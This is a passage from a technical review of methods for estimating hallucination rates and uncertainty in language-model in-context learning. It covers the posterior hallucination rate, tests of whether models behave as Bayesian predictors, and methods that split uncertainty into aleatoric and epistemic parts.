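$$\text{MHR} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left\{\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}) < \hat{Q}_\epsilon^{\text{eval}}\right\}$$

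The model generates the responses $y_i$ from the original context, and the threshold is the $\epsilon$-quantile of the log probabilities of responses it generates from the extended context. Doob's theorem again justifies this, since it implies that enough real examples would reveal the real mechanism. The MHR is only for evaluation, because a user with extra labelled examples could add them to the prompt.

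At epsilon 0.05, the PHR followed the MHR closely on all six tasks for both models, and for Llama-2 it also did so at other values of epsilon. This supports one step of the algorithm because it suggests that the model's generated examples affect its later predictions much as real examples do.

Agreement between the two rates is not evidence that either is correct, because the same model generates and scores the responses in both cases. If a model splits its answers evenly between two labels whatever the context, its PHR and MHR at epsilon 0.05 are both zero, although half its answers are wrong. A long context also makes agreement more likely. According to the first version of the paper, the MHR adds as many real examples as the PHR generates, which is five here. After 32 examples, another five, real or generated, will often change the predictions very little, and both rates then compare the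 model's responses with nearly the same predictions that produced them.

### Agreement with the error rate

The second stand-in, the empirical error rate, is the share of the model's $K$ responses that differ from the label in the dataset. This comparison is more demanding because the labels don't come from the model. Jesson and colleagues set epsilon to 0.75 here, which leaves only the most probable label in the likely set.

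The PHR followed Llama-2's error rate closely on SST2, Subjectivity and AG News, but not on Medical QP, RTE or WNLI, where the model did little better than chance. Jesson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's inability to do these tasks, which means its predictions approximate the posterior predictive poorly.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Take a task with two labels and any epsilon above 0.5. Let $p$ be the probability of the label that the model favours given the original context, and let $a$ be the share of extensions after which it still favours that label. With perfect sampling,

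$$\text{PHR} = a(1 - p) + (1 - a)p$$

If the generated examples never change the favoured label, $a$ is 1 and the PHR is $1 - p$. The error rate for that query is also $1 - p$ if the favoured label is correct, as it is on most queries for a capable model, but it is $p$ if the label is wrong. A model that gives its favoured label a probability of 0.8 on every query, but favours the correct label on only half of them, has an error rate of 0.5 and a PHR of 0.2.

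Gemma-2 did well on RTE as well as on the three tasks that Llama-2 could do, and the PHR followed its error rate there too. This supports the view that the PHR depends on the model's capability. WNLI remained a failure, but on Medical QP the PHR tracked the error rate well even though Gemma-2 was close to chance, which surprised Jesson and colleagues.

The formula suggests one possible reason. If a model is undecided, so that $p$ is about 0.5, the PHR is about 0.5 for any value of $a$. If the two labels are equally common, the model's error rate is also about 0.5. The two rates can therefore match even when the model can't do the task, as long as its probabilities reflect that. The PHR doesn't detect when a model is confident but inaccurate. The follow-up test by Jesson and colleagues is meant to identify such cases.

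### More samples, longer extensions and a larger model

On SST2, Jesson and colleagues also varied the algorithm's settings and tried the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The table shows R² for the PHR as a predictor of each stand-in.

| Model | Generated examples ($N - n$) | Extensions ($M$) | Responses ($K$) | R² for MHR | R² for error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (baseline) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.618 | 0.702 |
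| 7B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.611 | 0.705 |
| 7B | 5 | 20 | 50 | 0.653 | 0.711 |
| 7B | 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| 7B | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.652 | 0.764 |
| 7B | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| 13B | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.607 | 0.669 |
| 13B | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.669 | 0.729 |

More extensions and more responses improved both figures. This is expected, since noise in the PHR lowers R², as does noise in the MHR, which is itself estimated from $K$ responses.

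Doubling only the number of generated examples had mixed effects, although Jesson and colleagues write that it made performance worse. R² rose slightly for the error rate, from 0.702 to 0.705, and fell by 0.007 for the MHR. The mean absolute error rose for both, from 0.039 to 0.045 for the MHR and from 0.041 to 0.045 for the error rate. With more samples as well, generating more examples raised R² for the MHR and lowered it for the error rate.

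Most of these differences are probably too small to interpret. Going from 10 to 20 extensions with 100 responses each lowered R² for the MHR from 0.681 to 0.652, although extra samples should not make an estimate worse. If chance can move the figures by 0.03, the table doesn't show whether longer extensions help or whether the PHR works less well for the larger model. The table also covers only SST2, one of the tasks that suit the method best.

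### Simpler predictors

The value of an R² of 0.70 for the error rate depends on how well a method that needs less computation would do. This comparison is important because, by the formula above, the PHR at epsilon 0.75 is one minus the model's probability for the favoured label whenever the generated examples leave that label unchanged. This also holds for the four labels in AG News. A user can get the favoured label's probability from a single pass over the original prompt, without generating examples.

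The extensions add information only when they change the favoured label. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. If all ten extensions still favour "positive", the PHR is 0.1, but if two of them favour "negative", it rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. This rise could be a valuable warning that the examples leave the task unclear, but the experiments do not test whether it improves predictions of the error rate. Jesson and colleagues plot the entropy of the responses beside the error rate for both models, and the two generally fall together as the context grows. But they do not test whether the PHR predicts the error rate better than entropy or the probability of the favoured label does.

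The experiments also compare the PHR with mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty derived from the same extensions. In the regression experiment, mutual information also predicted the THR, but the relationship was S-shaped, while the PHR's was closer to a straight line. In the language experiments with Llama-2, mutual information correlated strongly with the PHR and also correlated with the MHR and the error rate. This supports the claim that the PHR measures uncertainty about the task. The comparison doesn't show that the extensions are worth generating, because mutual information needs them too.

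*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) could have filled this gap by using the PHR as a baseline, since its experiments include AG News with ten examples in the prompt. Its baselines are instead the entropy of the model's predictions, semantic entropy, and UQ_ICL, a 2024 method that attributes epistemic uncertainty to variation in the model's parameters or the make-up of the prompt.

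## Whether language models meet the Bayesian assumption

The theorem behind the PHR holds for an exact Bayesian predictor, but the algorithm uses a language model. Researchers can't observe a language model's prior directly, but they can check whether its predictions have properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. Of these, exchangeability and the martingale property matter most for the PHR.

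### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A model is exchangeable if the order of the examples does not change their joint probability. Write $z_i$ for the pair $(x_i, y_i)$. Then for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_m) = p(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(m)})$$

Examples that are independent given a mechanism are always exchangeable, because a product of probabilities is the same in any order. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If a model is exchangeable for sequences of every length, then under mild conditions there is a prior over mechanisms for which

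$$p(z_1, \dots, z_m) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(z_i \mid f)\, dP(f)$$

An exchangeable model therefore behaves as if it had a prior, even if nobody built one into it. A language model processes text in order, so nothing in its design guarantees exchangeability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples reduced a model's accuracy at text classification from state-of-the-art to the level of random guessing.

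The martingale property is a weaker requirement that follows from exchangeability. It says that, for every $k$,

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid \mathcal{D}_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$$

The right side averages over what the model might generate in between. In the invented news case, "Olympics" has probability 0.24 given the original context. The model next generates either a section name (probability 0.76), which lowers the probability of "Olympics" to 0.063, or another topic (probability 0.24), which raises it to 0.8. The average is 0.76 × 0.063 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same as before.

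The average prediction should stay the same because generated examples contain no new information about the task. Falck and colleagues call a shift in the average an "introspective hallucination". The martingale property also ensures that predictions converge as the extension grows, and that their limits average to the original prediction. *From Drift to Coherence* explains that this guarantees the existence of a latent variable that captures epistemic uncertainty, and that this variable can replace the mechanism in the PHR. If the property fails badly, the algorithm still returns a number, but its extensions no longer represent tasks that are plausible given the original context.

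Having the property does not make a model accurate, since a model that always splits its answers evenly between two labels satisfies it perfectly.

### Tests on coin flips, normal data and patient records

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data:

- coin flips with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
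- patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one have a disease

The prompts said that the data were independent draws and, for the coins and normal data, named the type of distribution. Each model continued those sequences 200 times. To detect drift, one statistic compared the averages of the first and second halves of each continuation. Another measured whether a generated value was as closely related to later values as to the next one. The researchers put a reference Bayesian model through the same procedure, and a language model failed if its statistic fell outside the reference model's 95% interval.

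With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, models failed more often. When the two open models generated 1,000 flips after 100 observed ones, the continuations drifted steadily towards heads.

The normally distributed data were harder for the models, partly because each number takes several tokens. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated values, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed. With a mean of 0, models often passed on short continuations. GPT-4 was not tested on the normal data. On the patient records, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference model.

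GPT-3.5 passed the normal test but was still not Bayesian. Its generated values had a variance of 0.71, whereas any Bayesian model that knows the noise has variance 1 must predict a variance above 1. Even without drift, this error would make the PHR too high, while the overly wide predictions in the earlier invented case made it too low. If the predictions were normal and correctly centred, the PHR would be 0.05 but the THR only about 0.02.

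A third test measured how quickly epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the context includes more coin flips. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few flips. Overconfidence with short contexts is a particular problem for the PHR because it would lower the estimate where hallucinations are most common. GPT-3 (the larger version) and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

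GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them less Bayesian. The evidence is weak because there were so few models, but it matters because most people now use instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar artificial data brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

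### Are the tests too strict?

Jesson and colleagues reply that these tests are "stringent" and that a Bayesian view of in-context learning is still useful in practice. The short continuations in their language experiments give this reply some support. They generate only five examples, and most models passed the coin-flip tests with continuations of ten or more. They also saw no drift after 30 generated examples in their line and cubic regressions, although they had trained the transformer on exactly those problems.

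The tests were lenient in other respects. Falck and colleagues discarded outlying continuations, checked only two consequences of the martingale property, and told the models what kind of data to expect. A coin flip is also much easier to generate than a news snippet with a matching label. The claim that the PHR is useful in practice rests mainly on its agreement with error rates. This agreement provides little evidence about the Bayesian assumption, because at epsilon 0.75 the PHR and the error rate can agree even when the generated examples have no effect.

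My reading of the dispute would be out of place here, but the numbers allow a more specific conclusion: 

five generated examples are probably few enough to avoid serious drift, and several hundred are not.

### Longer extensions bring more drift

Truncation, however, is a reason to use a longer extension, because a short one recovers only part of the PHR's excess over epsilon. The lengths that Falck and colleagues tested show this conflict. The third column below applies the earlier approximation for the unknown-mean case, $(N-n)/(N+1)$.

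| Observed flips | Generated flips | Share of the excess recovered in the unknown-mean case | Result of the coin-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 33% | Most models pass |
| 50 | 100 | 66% | More frequent failures |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% | Severe drift in the open models |

Falck and colleagues explain why a model is more likely to depart from Bayesian prediction over a longer sequence. If it departs with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $m$ steps is $1 - (1-p)^m$. With an illustrative $p$ of 0.01, the chance is 5% for five steps, 22% for 25 and 63% for 100.

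Drift can also bias the PHR upwards. Suppose a model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3. With epsilon at 0.05, neither outcome is a hallucination, so the PHR should be zero. If the extensions drift until heads has a probability of 0.96, tails falls to 0.04 and drops out of the likely set, so the estimate rises to 0.3. A user who lengthens the extensions and sees the estimate rise can't tell whether the increase comes from reduced truncation error or from drift.

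### Approximately Bayesian models

A model that fails an exact test may still be close to Bayesian prediction, or it may be far from it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes measuring the distance by code length, the sum of the negative log probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in a sequence. Even if a model is not exactly exchangeable, its code length can be close to a Bayesian predictor's if its individual predictions are close to the Bayesian ones.

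That would be reassuring about average predictions but less so about the PHR, which depends on a threshold. If a label has probability 0.06 under the ideal predictor and 0.04 under the model, the difference adds less than 0.005 nats to the expected code length. But at epsilon 0.05, it turns an acceptable answer into a hallucination.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to reasoning instead of worked examples. It regresses the change in a model's belief on the model's prior belief. The coefficient should be zero, since a Bayesian's prior belief does not predict the direction of the next update. The score tests a different ability, so a good result would not show that a model's generated examples are suitable for the PHR.

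### Comparing real examples with generated ones

To detect missing capability, which the PHR can overlook, Jesson and colleagues adapted posterior predictive checks, a standard way of testing a Bayesian model against data. Their generative predictive p-value requires a context of $n$ examples and a held-out set of real ones:

1. Extend the context with generated examples, as for the PHR.
2. From the extended context, generate $n$ separate new examples.
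3. Compute the average negative log probability per token of the new examples and of the held-out ones. This measures how surprising each set is to the model.
4. Repeat, and report the share of repetitions in which the generated set is at least as surprising as the held-out set.

A low p-value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real examples than to the ones it generates, and the user then concludes that the model can't do the task.

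The score in step 3 has two versions. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) version scores both sets given the extended context. The negative log marginal likelihood (NLML) version uses the original context for both generation and scoring. It needs no extensions, which saves computation and avoids drift.

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could separate two tasks that Llama-2-7B does well, SST2 and AG News, from two on which it barely beats guessing, RTE and Medical QP. They used 4 to 64 examples, ten generated examples per extension and 20 repetitions. The NLL version was right more than half the time at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The NLML version generally was too, except with few examples and a low threshold. (With 20 repetitions the p-value moves in steps of 0.05, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 are equivalent.)

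Across these tests and others on regression and images, NLML had better precision, so it was less likely to reject a task the model could do. NLL had better recall, so it missed fewer tasks the model could not do. NLL at a threshold of 0.05 was generally more accurate than NLML at any threshold.

The difference makes sense because each extension commits the NLL version to one guess about the task. When the context is short, that guess is often wrong, so real examples look unlikely even under a capable model. This lowers precision, but it also makes NLL useful for detecting too little context. In polynomial regression, lower NLL p-values were associated with larger prediction errors, while NLML p-values were not. Jesson and colleagues therefore recommend NLL when errors have serious consequences and NLML when computation or needless refusals are the main concern.

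The score covers every token of an example, including the query, and the label is only a small part of that. This weakness affects the language results. If a model gives "similar" and "different" a probability of one half each, real and generated labels both have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 nats, so the labels provide no evidence that the model is guessing. Any such evidence must come from the text of the questions. Separating medical questions from film reviews may therefore partly reflect how well the model imitates each kind of text, rather than how well it answers.

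### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The PHR gives one number, but a user may want to know how much uncertainty more examples could remove. Jesson and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the response and the mechanism:

$$I(Y; F \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n) = H(Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(Y \mid x, F) \mid \mathcal{D}_n\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the first term is total uncertainty and the second is its aleatoric part. In the news case, total uncertainty is 0.80 bits. The section mechanism has no entropy and the topic mechanism has 0.72 bits. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.22 bits, and the epistemic part is 0.58 bits.

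Mutual information can be calculated without choosing an epsilon. Its strong correlation with the PHR in the experiments is to be expected. In the unknown-mean case, for example, mutual information equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/n)$, so it falls towards zero as $n$ grows, while the PHR falls towards epsilon. Both estimates also use the same extensions, so their agreement does not show that the extensions are sound. If drift raises the entropy of later predictions, the estimated mutual information can be negative, which is impossible for a Bayesian model.

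#### Choosing one extra query

In practice, Jayasekera and colleagues add only one extra query at a time. Each estimate is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty, so they try several queries and keep the lowest estimate. Small changes to the user's query worked well as candidates for numerical data, and for text they used another language model to rephrase the question.

If the model isn't Bayesian, the bound can fail, and picking the lowest value then favours the candidates for which it fails. The researchers take two precautions. They shuffle the context several times and average the predictions, which reduces the effect of order. They also check the martingale property directly, discarding any query that shifts the model's average prediction by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that passing this check does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

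On artificial data with Qwen2.5-14B, epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the examples and aleatoric uncertainty peaked at the boundary between classes, as they should. The researchers then used the method in a game in which the model repeatedly chooses one of five buttons with unknown chances of a reward. Using epistemic instead of total uncertainty to guide exploration reduced losses in the worst runs in all six settings and reduced average losses in four of them.

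Results on real questions were weaker. The task was to detect questions from a different dataset than the examples, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Epistemic uncertainty scored higher than total uncertainty in four of six pairs of datasets, but it scored below 0.5 in three. The researchers also tried a martingale posterior built from generated examples. Its results depended heavily on which statistical model they fitted to those examples, and its total uncertainty did not match the entropy of the language model's own predictions.

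#### Using internal activations

In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues identify the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to recognizing the task. They sum these heads' activations for the user's prompt and inject the result back into the model about a third of the way through its layers. The entropy of the resulting prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the total uncertainty is epistemic. The method avoids drift because it generates no extra examples, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also uses one injected vector in place of an average over all plausible mechanisms, and the researchers acknowledge that the link to a true posterior is uncertain.

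They also propose a controlled evaluation with multiple-choice questions built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they flip some example labels or vary the mix of questions with one and two correct answers. To raise epistemic uncertainty, they rephrase the query and insert special characters. A good aleatoric measure should rise with the first kind of change and stay the same under the second. They score this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure always rises with the change and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

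| Change | Model | Injected vector | Total entropy | Desired value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of question types | Llama-2-7B | 0.640 | 0.514 | High |
| Mix of question types | Llama-2-70B | 0.292 | 0.208 | High |
| Flipped labels | Llama-2-70B | 0.798 | 0.734 | High |
| Flipped labels | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.751 | 0.737 | High |
| Altered query | Llama-2-70B | 0.026 | 0.081 | Near 0 |
| Altered query | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.289 | 0.295 | Near 0 |

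The injected vector did better in every row, but only by a tiny margin for Qwen2.5-7B, the newer model. On altered queries for that model, semantic entropy was closer to zero, at 0.089. A separate test with Llama-2-7B measured how well each method detected wrong answers, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. On school mathematics problems, the injected vector scored 0.749 and total entropy scored 0.554. On AG News the scores were almost equal, at 0.845 and 0.843.

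The evaluation is a useful advance because it deliberately changes the source of uncertainty, but it separates the sources imperfectly. Flipping labels makes a task noisier, but it also makes the task harder to infer from a few examples, which raises epistemic uncertainty too. Chung and colleagues chose their changes partly by applying the decomposition from Jayasekera and colleagues to toy problems, where only the larger models showed a clean separation. The benchmark therefore relies on some of the Bayesian assumptions that it could otherwise help to test.
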